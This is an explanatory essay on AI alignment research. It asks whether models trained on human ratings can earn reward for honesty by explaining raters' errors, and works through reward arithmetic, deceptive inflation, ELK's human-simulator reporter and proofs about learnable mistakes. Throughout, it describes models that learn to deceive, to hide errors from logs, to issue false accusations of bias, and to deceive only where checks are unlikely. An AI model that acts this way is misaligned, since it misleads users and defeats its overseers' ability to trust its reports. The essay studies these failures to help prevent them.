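# Can an AI model win approval for honest answers by explaining raters' errors to them?

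## The proposal and the rating problem it answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a truthful or helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. However, people make mistakes, some of them predictable. When raters share a false belief, an answer that fits the belief can score higher than a true one, and training then pushes the model towards the false answer. One proposed remedy is for the model to point out the mistake, show why it is one, and leave the choice to the rater.

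### From ratings to reward

The procedure starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and that developers have usually trained further to imitate good answers. Raters, the people whose scores or choices are used in training, see a question with two answers and pick the one they think is better. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these choices. Given a question and an answer, it returns a number, the reward, which stands in for a rater's opinion. An algorithm then adjusts the first model in small steps to increase the reward its answers receive, often with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Developers use a reward model because this adjustment needs far more scored answers than people could read.

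A common way to fit the reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If raters split evenly between answers A and B, the two receive equal rewards. If 80% of raters choose A, the fitted difference r(A) − r(B) is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. This reward reflects how raters vote, so an answer's truth affects the reward only to the extent that raters can recognise it.

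### A positive test for a rare disease

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test catches 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. A user with no symptoms and no special reason to take the test gets a positive result and asks a model how likely they are to be ill.

Suppose also that most raters expect a figure of about 90%. They have confused the share of ill people who test positive with the share of people testing positive who are ill. The second share is much smaller because there are so many more healthy people that even a modest false alarm rate produces more false positives than true ones. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive. Only 9 of the roughly 98 people who test positive are ill, so the risk is about 9%.

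Three answers are open to a model with this information:

- The deceptive answer: "The test catches 90 of every 100 people who have the disease. Your result is positive, so your risk is about 90 in 100."
- The bare honest answer: "Your risk is about 9 in 100."
- The honest answer with a bias explanation: "Your risk is about 9 in 100. Many people expect about 90, because the test catches 90 of every 100 ill people. But picture 1,000 people taking it. Ten are ill, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, about 89 test positive as well. You are one of those 98 or so, and only 9 of them are ill."

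An honest answer here is one that reports what the model's own information best supports. A deceptive answer scores well by leaving the rater with a belief that this information does not support. The deceptive answer above does this with a true first sentence. A bias explanation identifies the rater's error and shows why it is an error, so that the rater can judge again.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 raters hold the mistaken belief and vote by it, while the other 20 know better. The bare honest answer therefore gets 20 votes against the deceptive answer's 80. A reward model fitted to these votes gives a reward gap, meaning the reward of the honest answer minus that of the best available deceptive one, of about −1.39. Training then moves the model towards telling people with positive tests that they are almost certainly ill.

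Random mistakes don't reverse the raters' preference if each rater makes them less than half the time. Suppose all 100 raters understand the test, but each clicks the wrong button 30% of the time. The honest answer still wins 70% of the votes. The gap is about +0.85, which is smaller than it would be with careful raters but has the right sign, and collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of it. If a share *s* of raters hold the false belief and every rater slips with probability *e*, the honest answer's share of the vote exceeds one half by (1 − 2*s*)(1 − 2*e*)/2. As long as *e* is below one half, slips can only shrink the gap, and its sign depends on *s* alone. Once more than half the raters share the belief, hiring more people like them just measures the wrong preference more precisely. "Systematic error" and "bias" both refer to mistakes like this shared false belief, which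 raters make predictably and in one direction.

### Why training picks up the error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this one of the points in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 20, he argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a system which learns faithfully from their feedback learns the errors too. He attributes the problem to the raters, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The best prediction of what people will say has to include their mistakes. In the medical case, a reward model that scored the 9% answer above the 90% answer would fit the recorded votes worse than one that did the reverse. Developers ordinarily judge reward models by this fit, so a model that reproduces the mistake more reliably is rated as better.

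Yudkowsky goes on to claim that perfectly maximising such rewards would kill the people who assign them. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about point 20, opens with the question of why a reward model that is a little off, in a predictable direction, should do more than a little harm. The reply is that small errors everywhere would do only a little harm, and the danger lies in regions where ratings are far from what people want. One example in the dialogue is a day at a theme park, where queuing takes up 95% of the time but perhaps 30% of the memory. The medical test is similar, since raters may be accurate about most things a user could ask but wrong by a factor of ten about positive tests for rare diseases.

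The dialogue also describes how the damage can grow over repeated rounds of training. Raters penalise the misleading answers they catch and reward the ones they miss, so training comes to favour those that are hardest to catch. Fitting a reward model in advance doesn't remove the problem, since the model in training can exploit the reward model's mistakes as it would have exploited the rater's. But the participant who raised the first doubt notes that training rewards a mixture of looking good and being good, and that the model should keep some of the genuine good. That seems right, and it bears on how dangerous the finished model would be, but it doesn't help on the questions where the false answer wins the vote.

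A smaller example shows what general lesson a model could draw from such votes. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) imagines someone training a model to stop repeating superstitions, such as the one about broken mirrors and seven years of bad luck, by marking a long list of answers right or wrong. Suppose the person marks one of them incorrectly and the model's information is good enough to reveal it. The rule "tell the truth" now disagrees with one mark. The rule "tell the questioner what the questioner believes" agrees with all of them. The example is idealised, because real training fits its data only approximately and one bad label among millions would hardly register. Regular errors are another matter, since they recur across thousands of labels and all point the same way. (With no errors at all the two rules would tie, and a tie gives training no reason to choose honesty.)

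Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the same problem in terms of incentives in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a very capable model, called Alex, on human feedback across many kinds of task, with only basic safety measures. When Alex has the right answer and its evaluators are wrong, honesty predictably earns less reward than agreement. Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, or that species arose by natural selection, it would probably get more reward by lying about the discovery or softening it than by reporting it straight. She adds that it would be surprising if today's developers didn't also mistake some truths for dangerous or immoral lies.

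Cotra says in a footnote that more intelligent and thoughtful reviewers would fix that particular problem, but that Alex would still have an incentive to play on whatever biases they had. In the medical case, a panel of statisticians would vote for the 9% answer, and the gap on that question would turn positive. But the statisticians would still make errors on other questions, and training would reward answers that matched those errors. The size of the remaining problem depends on how many such errors there are and how much reward a model can gain from them, and Cotra doesn't try to measure either. Her argument is about which way training pushes the model, and it requires only that on some questions the model has better information than the rater and the rater doesn't know it.

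### Telling the rater

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects team members' comments on Yudkowsky's list, including two reactions to point 20. One commenter mostly agrees but finds the point misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model cannot easily exploit the remaining errors. Another accepts the literal claim and is unsure whether developers can build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback.

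The proposal offers one possible source of that self-correction. Yudkowsky and Cotra both compare the deceptive answer with an honest answer that doesn't address the rater's mistake. An aligned model, one that is really trying to serve the people it works for, can also tell the rater that people tend to get this kind of question wrong, explain how, and let the rater decide with that in mind. This doesn't override the rater or require anyone to decide beforehand which of the rater's opinions are mistakes. If the explanation is good, a rater who cares about getting the answer right will change their vote, and the model will be rewarded for the honest answer.

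Yudkowsky's own description of the errors lends this some support. A model that reliably exploits a mistake needs an accurate picture of when raters will make it. If that picture is also compact, the model has enough information to describe the mistake to the rater briefly. The medical explanation above takes six sentences and requires only counting. With the invented numbers from before, 20 of 100 raters already favour the honest answer, so the explanation would need to change the minds of only 31 of the other 80 to reverse the sign of the reward gap.

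However, that calculation assumes the deceptive answer stays the same, and training can change it. The honest answer has to beat the best deceptive answer the model could give, and deceptive answers can include explanations too. For example, the model could say, "Your risk is about 90 in 100. Many people talk themselves out of a positive result because they would rather not believe it. But of every 100 people with this disease, the test catches 90." This reads like an explanation of a bias and names a mistake that people really do make, but it supports the wrong figure. A rater who can't tell a sound correction from a fake one may pick whichever agrees with their first guess.

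Another difficulty is that the proposal describes what an "aligned", or well-meaning, model would do, but training determines whether the model stays well-meaning. Cotra argues that a model that developed a benevolent goal early on, and gave up reward because of it, would be under constant pressure to drop the goal or stop acting on it. A model that explains every error and loses the vote each time would face the same pressure. Good intentions can lead it to explain errors at first, but it will keep doing so only if raters reward the explanations.

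### Three places to put the explanation

In the simplest arrangement, the explanation is part of the answer that the rater judges, as in the medical example. Cotra's list of basic safety measures includes a similar one, in which the model must justify its choices and people evaluate the justification along with the choice. She expects such measures to improve the behaviour that evaluators can see and to change what maximises reward, but not to make honesty the best way to maximise it. Because the explanation now affects the reward, training will make explanations more convincing, but not necessarily more correct. Explanations can also change votes only while people are still voting. A reward model fitted before explanations were introduced will score explained answers by whatever pattern it found in the old votes, so raters have to see explained answers, both honest and deceptive, among the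 comparisons that the reward model learns from.

A separate assistant, either another model or a second copy of the one answering, could instead tell the rater what is wrong with the answer or with the rater's likely reaction to it. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes an eight-year-old who must choose among adult job candidates and gets them to criticise one another, so that the child need only verify basic facts. In the medical case, the assistant could object that the deceptive answer leaves out the 990 healthy people, and the rater could check that by counting. The assistant has no stake in the answer's score if developers reward it for something else. That other reward is the weak point, because if it also comes from raters' approval, the assistant too can benefit from their errors. Cotra mentions schemes in which copies of a model have incentives to expose each other's lies,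 and thinks they all call for significant caution.

The explanation can also come before any rating begins, as training for the raters. Ten minutes on false alarms, taught with counts of people, might help raters with every question about medical tests. There is also much less temptation to slant such a lesson, because no answer gains directly from it. But developers can only teach raters about mistakes they already know of, whereas an explanation from the model might reveal mistakes nobody has noticed. A lesson written by the model might do this too, but someone would have to check that it was true. A lesson written by people would produce better-informed raters of the kind in Cotra's footnote, who make one error fewer but still make an unknown number of others.

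Under any of these arrangements, the proposal works if two conditions hold. The model must be able to explain the error to this particular rater, in words the rater can follow and with evidence the rater can check. The explained honest answer must then outscore the best deceptive answer, including deceptive answers that come with their own explanations. The medical test easily meets the first condition, since anyone who can subtract 10 from 1,000 can follow the argument. Cotra's Church example may well not meet it, because an examiner in the 1400s had no telescope and had reasons to treat the claim as a danger to souls, so part of what Alex knew might have been impossible to convey. Even for the medical test, the second condition is uncertain, because a rater can follow every step of the count and still vote for 90%.

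## When an explanation makes honesty pay, in theory

The explained honest answer has to score higher than the best deceptive answer, which may include a false claim that the rater is biased. So an explanation can persuade many raters and still persuade too few. A short calculation gives the number it needs.

### How many votes honesty needs

Suppose raters choose between an honest answer and a deceptive one, and a share *p* of them prefers the honest answer. Under the choice rule from the previous section, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

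Developers often train the model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from where it started. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). With two answers, this comes to:

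odds of honesty after training = odds of honesty before training × exp(reward gap / β)

In an example with invented numbers, a model gives the honest answer 90% of the time before training, and β is 0.1.

| Raters who prefer the honest answer | Reward gap | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | over 99.99% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 86.5% |
| 44.5% | −0.22 | 50% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% |
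| 60% | +0.41 | 0.2% |

If an explanation raises the honest share of the vote from 20% to 40%, twice as many raters get the question right, but the trained model still deceives in 86.5% of its answers. Raising the share another 20 points, to 60%, would almost eliminate the deception, and most of that change happens within a few points of the balance at 44.5%. We can therefore learn little about the trained model from an experiment that finds explanations "help" raters, unless it also reports whether the honest share ends up above or below that balance.

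The balance point is below 50% because the model started out mostly honest, but even a large head start lowers it only modestly. It is 38.7% of the vote for a model that starts at 99% honest and 33.4% for one that starts at 99.9%. To stay honest at least half the time when raters prefer the honest answer only 20% of the time, the model would need starting odds of about a million to one in favor of honesty. Developers could raise β instead. At β = 1, the model that started at 90% would still be honest 69% of the time with only 20% of the vote, but the heavier penalty would also limit every improvement that training was meant to produce.

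The same arithmetic applies to the hope that honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy for a model to learn, so that training might settle on it even if it earns less reward. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra thinks it is brittle to bet that training will be strong enough to produce a very capable model, yet weak enough to leave it honest when dishonesty predictably earns more. If naturalness gives honesty a head start, that could decide close votes, but the head start would have to be enormous to decide lopsided ones.

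### Explanations on the other side

The calculation takes the deceptive answer as given, so a developer can easily test explanations against the wrong one. Suppose the explained honest answer gets 60% of the vote against a bare deceptive answer, but only 40% against a deceptive answer that falsely accuses the rater of bias. A developer who tested only the bare version would expect 0.2% of answers to be deceptive. If the starting model were as likely to make the false accusation as the bare deceptive claim, the actual figure would be close to 86.5%.

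A false accusation might be rare at the start, which would protect honesty for a while. Suppose the starting model gives the explained honest answer 90% of the time, the bare deceptive answer 9.9% of the time, and the false accusation 0.1% of the time. With the votes above and β = 0.1, training raises the false accusation to only 6%. But if developers then run a second round with the same votes, and measure drift from the model the first round produced, the false accusation rises to 79%. Two such rounds have the same effect as one round with β cut in half, so a penalty that looks cautious in each round can restrain the model very little overall.

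A true explanation could have an advantage because the rater can check it. A model can easily accuse any doubtful rater of wishful thinking without citing any facts, and if the rater objects, it can treat the objection as further evidence of bias. A sound explanation of the medical test also says that people tend to go wrong, but it rests on a count of the healthy people who test positive, which the rater can redo.

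Suppose a share *c* of raters can check the steps and then vote for the honest answer. The others vote by first impression, which is right for 20% of them. The honest answer then gets *c* + 0.2(1 − *c*) of the vote, and it wins a majority once *c* exceeds 37.5%. If the false explanation persuades everyone who can't check, only the raters who can check vote for the honest answer, so *c* must exceed 50%. This model is crude, since people check some steps and trust others. Still, it shows why making the true explanation easier to check helps, even though making both explanations more persuasive may not.

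In an appendix, Cotra writes that she expects rated justifications, the similar safeguard on her list, to work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a question with little effort. In policy, economics, sociology and parts of biology, evaluators have to weigh less conclusive arguments, and readers with different prior beliefs can draw different conclusions from even a careful study.

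Cotra also points out that people can be wrong about what counts as good evidence. In her example of the medieval Church, evaluators would defer to scripture and papal declarations when sources conflict. They would reward a model more for a scriptural argument than for an astronomical one, whichever conclusion it supported. An explanation that corrects a mistaken belief about the planets may therefore fail because the evaluators are also wrong about which arguments to trust. Cotra grants that asking for persuasive arguments probably makes answers somewhat more correct on average, but she objects that a less honest answer would still score better in some cases.

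### Honest on 95% of questions

Explanations will work on some questions and not on others, and a model can learn to be honest only where they work. Suppose they succeed on 95% of questions, where 80% of raters then prefer the honest answer, and fail on the other 5%, where only 20% do. The honest answer's reward is 1.39 higher than the deceptive answer's when the explanation succeeds and 1.39 lower when it fails. A model that is honest on the 95% and deceptive on the 5% gets an average reward per question about 0.07 higher than a model that is always honest, and about 1.32 higher than one that always deceives.

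So explanations this good would make constant deception a poor strategy, but they wouldn't make complete honesty the best one. Cotra argues more generally that if even a few training situations reward dishonesty, a model earns the most reward by looking out for them. Adding more questions on which explanations succeed doesn't remove the incentive to deceive on the others, because the penalised objective has a separate solution for each question. A model that can treat the questions separately will stay honest on the 95% and still drift to deception on the 5%.

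However, the model first has to identify the questions on which an explanation would fail. Deceiving a rater who would have followed the explanation loses the model 1.39, as much as successful deception gains. Deception therefore benefits the model only when, given what it knows, an explanation is more likely to fail than to work. Since explanations fail on 1 question in 20, the model needs a clue that raises the odds of failure at least nineteenfold. A less capable model may have no such clue, and it might then learn from training a general habit of honesty that carries over to the 5% of questions where explanations fail.

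That protection weakens as the model learns more about its raters. Cotra expects a very capable model to understand them in detail, much as a literature student may know how a professor's politics affect essay grades. Each failed explanation during training also gives the model evidence about where explanations fail. Developers would get little warning from average ratings, because the mixed policy scores higher than complete honesty and its false answers are concentrated on the questions where raters are least likely to notice them.

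### When the rewards are equal

Cotra argues that even if developers made sure that no training situation rewarded deception, honesty would only earn as much reward as what she calls playing the training game, which means doing whatever evaluators will reward. She suspects that training would still be more likely to produce a model that plays the training game, but she doesn't defend that claim in the essay.

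In the two-answer calculation, a gap of zero leaves the odds unchanged, so a model that starts at 90% honest stays at 90%. A tie doesn't push an honest model towards deception, but anything good about the outcome has to come from the starting model. The calculation also covers only visible answers. Two models could give the same honest answer to every training question, one because it is honest and the other because honesty scores well there, and raters voting on those answers couldn't distinguish them.

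### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far the rater has seen everything and drawn the wrong conclusion, but a rater may also lack information, for example when a model works in a computer terminal and the rater sees only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed training on such ratings in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief. The belief doesn't have to be reasonable. Standard training treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything, so with enough data it favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

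The theory compares how good a behaviour looks with how good it is. It defines two average errors, overestimation (how far outcomes look better than they are) and underestimation (how far they look worse), so that:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Two failures follow from this. In *deceptive inflation*, a model raises its apparent value while raising overestimation. In *overjustification*, it lowers the true value to look good by reducing underestimation. Assuming that the same events always produce the same observations, Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur when training picks a behaviour that looks best but isn't, and the truly best behaviour looks worse. By the equation, if the chosen behaviour has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best one, it must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

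In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages during the installation, and if this keeps a failure out of the log, the user loses another point. Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there or that it hid a failure.

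| Behaviour after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A logged failure has a total value of −4. The rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to be worth 1 or −5, for an average of −2. Hiding the error therefore looks better than admitting it, and training selects the assistant that hides errors. Lang and colleagues got the same result in all ten runs when they trained a small reward model on the choices of a simulated rater with these beliefs. Training would favour the open log only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

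A more suspicious rater creates a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that an assistant that doesn't mention it is hiding a failure. The assistant should stop after the drivers, which has a true value of 1. But the rater values stopping at −4.4, and correctly values an open attempt at the installation at −2.5. Training therefore selects an assistant that attempts an installation it should have skipped, because the open attempt proves that it isn't hiding a failure.

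The paper doesn't cover bias explanations directly. It excludes cases where an AI influences the rater by telling them things, such as a financial assistant that falsely says a client's assets are growing. But its definitions extend naturally to bias explanations if the explanation counts as part of what the rater observes. A false bias explanation is then a way to commit deceptive inflation, since it makes a bad answer look better than it is.

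An honest explanation risks overjustification, as another example in the paper shows. An assistant installs a second piece of software and can keep either a quiet log or a long one, which the user would rather not read. A successful installation scores 5 points and a failure scores −1, but the long log takes 1 point off a success. If success and failure are equally likely, the quiet log is worth 2 points on average and the long log 1.5. But if the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, the quiet log appears to be worth −0.25. Training then teaches the assistant to keep the long log, and the user loses half a point on average.

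A bias explanation can leave the user worse off in the same way. Someone who already understands false alarms gains nothing from six sentences about them. That seems acceptable if the alternative is a false answer. It would be worse if a model changed its advice to suit what it can demonstrate, as the assistant did with the doomed installation. For example, it might recommend an unnecessary second medical test because a clear result would persuade a rater who distrusts the arithmetic.

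Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who reasons perfectly and knows the model's exact policy, including how often it hides things. Apparent and true value then agree on average, so the problem disappears. They call this case unrealistic, but it shows that a rater would need to know how often the model's accusations of bias are false to discount them by the right amount. Training keeps changing that frequency, so a rater who learned last month how far to trust the model may now trust it too much.

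### Correcting for what the rater believes

Developers could try to account for the rater's mistake when they interpret the vote, instead of changing the rater's mind. If the developers of the installation assistant knew what the rater believed on seeing each log, they could look for a reward that explained the votes given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four versions of their examples where standard training had picked the wrong behaviour. The corrected training found the best behaviour in three, though the authors attributed one of those successes to luck.

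It failed in the first CUDA case above, where the installation works half the time and the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so no number of votes can show whether the rater would value the two kinds of success equally. Some rewards that fit every vote still favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, in cases without this ambiguity, sufficiently small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward.

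Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every sequence of events on a computer. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose describing beliefs by features, meaning broad properties that the rater cares about. An outcome's value is the sum, over all features, of how strongly each one is present multiplied by how much the rater likes it. The rater's vote depends on the same sum, but with the strengths the rater believes are present. Their definition covers a rater who sees everything but lacks the skill to judge it, such as someone assessing a mathematical proof.

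Lang and Forré illustrate the idea with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the hand had grasped it. Ordinary training credits the approval to what the hand did. Lang and Forré would instead credit it to grasping, which the raters believed they saw, so training would encourage real grasping.

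In the medical test example, the corrected reward would count a vote for the 90% answer as a vote for accuracy by a rater who was mistaken about which answer was accurate. The 9% answer would then earn the higher reward, even without an explanation. But the rater's values become ambiguous again if they have always judged an answer accurate exactly when it matched their first guess, because their votes would fit a preference for accuracy and a preference for agreement equally well. The method fully recovers the rater's values when the beliefs they form across all observations vary enough to separate features such as accuracy and agreement.

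This makes bias explanations useful even when they don't win every vote. When an explanation convinces a rater that their first guess was wrong, the rater knows that an accurate answer will disagree with that guess, so their next vote shows whether they value accuracy or agreement more. A few such cases could help developers interpret votes on questions without explanations.

The correction requires somebody to know what raters believe and where they are wrong. It also gives up an attraction of the original proposal, which left each decision to the rater. Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know raters' beliefs exactly. They show that an inexact belief model is enough if it can represent every set of values and votes that the exact one allows and meets the same condition about varied beliefs. They suggest building it from the internal features of large pretrained models, but this proposal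 is preliminary and the paper doesn't test it.

### Rewards that favour the truth

Cotra's argument depends on how people hand out rewards, and a cleverer rule might make truthfulness close to the best strategy. The easiest case to analyse is a calibrated evaluator, meaning that things they consider 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Suppose this evaluator gives answer A a 90% chance and answer B a 10% chance on each of 1,000 questions. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability they assign to the model's answer, always saying A earns about −0.11 per question. Honesty earns about −0.33, because the truth is B on roughly 100 of the questions.

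A calibrated evaluator expects about 100 surprises, even without knowing which questions will produce them, and this makes a better rule possible. Developers could stop rewarding plausible answers one by one and instead penalise a model whose surprising answers are too rare or too common overall. The flatterer that always says A would then lose, and the honest model would get nearly full marks. But a model that said B on 100 questions of its own choosing would score just as well, so the rule wouldn't select for honesty.

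The calibration assumption is a more serious problem, because it excludes the errors that the proposal is meant to fix. Suppose evaluators expect the right answer to be about 90% in 800 of 1,000 questions about positive tests for rare diseases. An honest model might never give that figure. The rule would penalise it for surprising the evaluators too often, while a model that matched their expectations would pass. Explanations could help by improving the evaluators' calibration first. But if the model being scored supplied those explanations, it would have a reason to shift the evaluators' expectations towards its own answers.

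Occasional checks against the truth avoid this dependence, at least where the truth eventually comes out. If deception gains 1.39 per answer and developers check a random 10% of answers, a penalty above 13.9 for each deceptive answer they catch makes deception lose on average. This works only if the model can't predict which answers they will check and the checkers don't share the raters' error. Cotra doubts the first condition because she expects a capable model to estimate how likely it is to be in a test and to deceive when the risk seems low.

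Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Peer prediction methods score an answer by how well it helps predict other respondents' answers, so nobody needs to know the right one. Their slides include a puzzle that shows why predictions about other people can be informative. The audience must say how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3, then guess the most common answer in the room.

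The small circle turns four times as it rolls around the outside of the larger one, but the ratio of the radii suggests three. Someone who has worked out the answer can often predict that others will say three, whereas someone who says three has less reason to expect others to say four. A good bias explanation likewise contains both the right answer and the answer most people give. However, a model that deceives raters also needs to predict their mistake, so the prediction alone doesn't show that its answer is honest. Comparing several models solves this problem only if they don't all make the same false claim, and training on the same raters' votes gives them a shared incentive to make it.

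## Errors that cannot be explained to the rater

A rater can check the explanation of the medical test by counting people. Other mistakes are harder to correct because the evidence against them depends on facts or concepts the rater doesn't have. The model can still tell the rater that they are mistaken, but a rater who can't check this has no more reason to believe it than to believe a false accusation of bias.

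### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes such a case in a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI uses a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the plan whose footage they would rate best. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake looks as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

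The predictor must represent the swap somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. Developers could therefore add a second output, called the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the building and people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

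Two different reporters would do well on the easy cases. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has computed about the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person would conclude from them. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. After an undetectable theft, the translator says that the diamond is gone, while the simulator says that it is safe. If the people labelling the easy cases ever make a mistake, training will favour the simulator because it copies the mistake, just as one wrongly marked superstition favoured the rule of telling people what they believe.

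Anyone can understand the statement "the diamond is gone". Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to such plain facts, and note that a person who learned of the tampering could reject the plan without knowing how it worked. The model can therefore easily name the rater's error, but showing that it is an error is hard because the footage looks the same whether or not the diamond is there, and the rater can't follow the plan.

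### Improving the rater's understanding

Christiano and colleagues propose training methods and then look for any coherent case in which each would fail. Several of their proposals try to help people better understand what they are labelling.

For example, a person could operate the building, try to fool other people and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. The operator knows about the attack, so these labels penalise a reporter that copies the observer. But they don't penalise a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all 100. That reporter would fail only on an attack that people couldn't have thought of, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors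 that nobody has discovered.

A bias explanation could easily correct the first observer, who overlooked an idea they would have understood. The operator need only mention weakness 9 for them to look for it. An observer could not understand the transistor attack until someone taught them new physics.

AI assistants might do the teaching. People extend their understanding by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI could speed up all of these. They make the generous assumption that developers can train assistants to do this work well and report the results honestly. The operator then learns what the assistants can teach and labels cases that no unaided person could have judged.

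The counterexample to this proposal depends on the cost of training. Developers produce the predictor by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. These steps don't have to make sense to anyone, whereas science advances through changes that people understand, and there is no general reason to expect the two processes to reach the same knowledge for the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost far more to train. If so, developers who could just afford the predictor couldn't afford to train a model that also explains what it knows, and the human simulator would not report any tampering that relied on the unexplained part.

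Christiano and colleagues say only that this is plausible, which is enough for their purpose because they want a method that works however the model thinks and adds little to the resources needed to train it. A developer using bias explanations could accept some failures or use more resources. The rater also needs to learn only enough to settle the question at hand, not everything the predictor has learned. We don't know how often teaching the rater even that much would take too many resources. But as the previous section showed, a model that can identify the questions where it would has an incentive to deceive on them, even if they are rare.

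### When the concepts don't match

Christiano and colleagues then imagine that people could skip the science and adopt the model's picture of the world directly. In this speculative idea, called *imitative generalisation*, a search would go through possible changes to human beliefs and find the one that let people predict the footage best. People would then have the best understanding that the available computing power could find.

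However, the picture of the world that best predicts the footage might not contain diamonds or robbers. A person who adopted it could predict every image from the camera and still not know how to answer the question about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. Some mismatches are easy to bridge. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, "the diamond is in the vault" means that the diamond is at one of the points inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, in which the model's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones. They also note that large language models already contain a lot of structure that people can't interpret.

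They don't conclude that translation is impossible. In one of their analogies, aliens simulating our universe give us the code and let us watch ourselves on a screen as it runs. Discovering the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it correspond to familiar things might take only a few, because the right answer might be obvious once someone thought of it. But the researchers have no general procedure for recognising the right answer. Without one, developers again have to choose between a translator and a simulator that look the same on every case they can check.

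When the model explains a bias in the medical example, it can give its actual reason, which is the count. If a mismatch leaves it with a reason that has no human equivalent, it has to give the rater a different argument. That argument could still be sound, and teachers often make such arguments. But the model's argument is then less closely tied to what it knows, and raters reward the argument for convincing them.

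### Mistakes that a model can learn

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, a model answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have the same report, so they can check an answer about the temperature. They have no record of sunshine, so the reward for an answer about sunshine can depend only on what somebody infers from the report, not on whether the sun shone.

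Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value the model considers most likely. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record and repeats one of his errors is honest but not truthful. They prove that for a sufficiently capable model with enough information to settle the question, the honest answer and the truthful answer are the same. In that case, developers who reward true answers are also rewarding honest ones, provided they can tell which answers are true.

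An evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* when the model can foresee it. Write *x* for everything the model can see, *Y* for the truth and *E* for the evaluator's verdict. The mistake is learnable if:

most likely value of *E* given *x* ≠ most likely value of *Y* given *x*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sun shines on 70% of cold, dry days, but evaluators associate cold with cloud and judge 80% of such days to be overcast. If a model earns one point for matching the evaluators' verdict, it averages 0.8 by saying "overcast" and 0.2 by saying "sunny", even though "sunny" is more likely to be true. Random slips, like the misplaced clicks in the medical example, wouldn't create this incentive, because the model can't predict when they will happen.

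Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make even one learnable mistake during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward is an *evaluation simulator*, a model that says what the evaluator believes. This is less drastic than it sounds, because a simulator still answers honestly wherever the evaluator is right, and they call a model dishonest if it gives even one dishonest answer. The result also applies only to models that answer optimally under every change of conditions, which no real model does.

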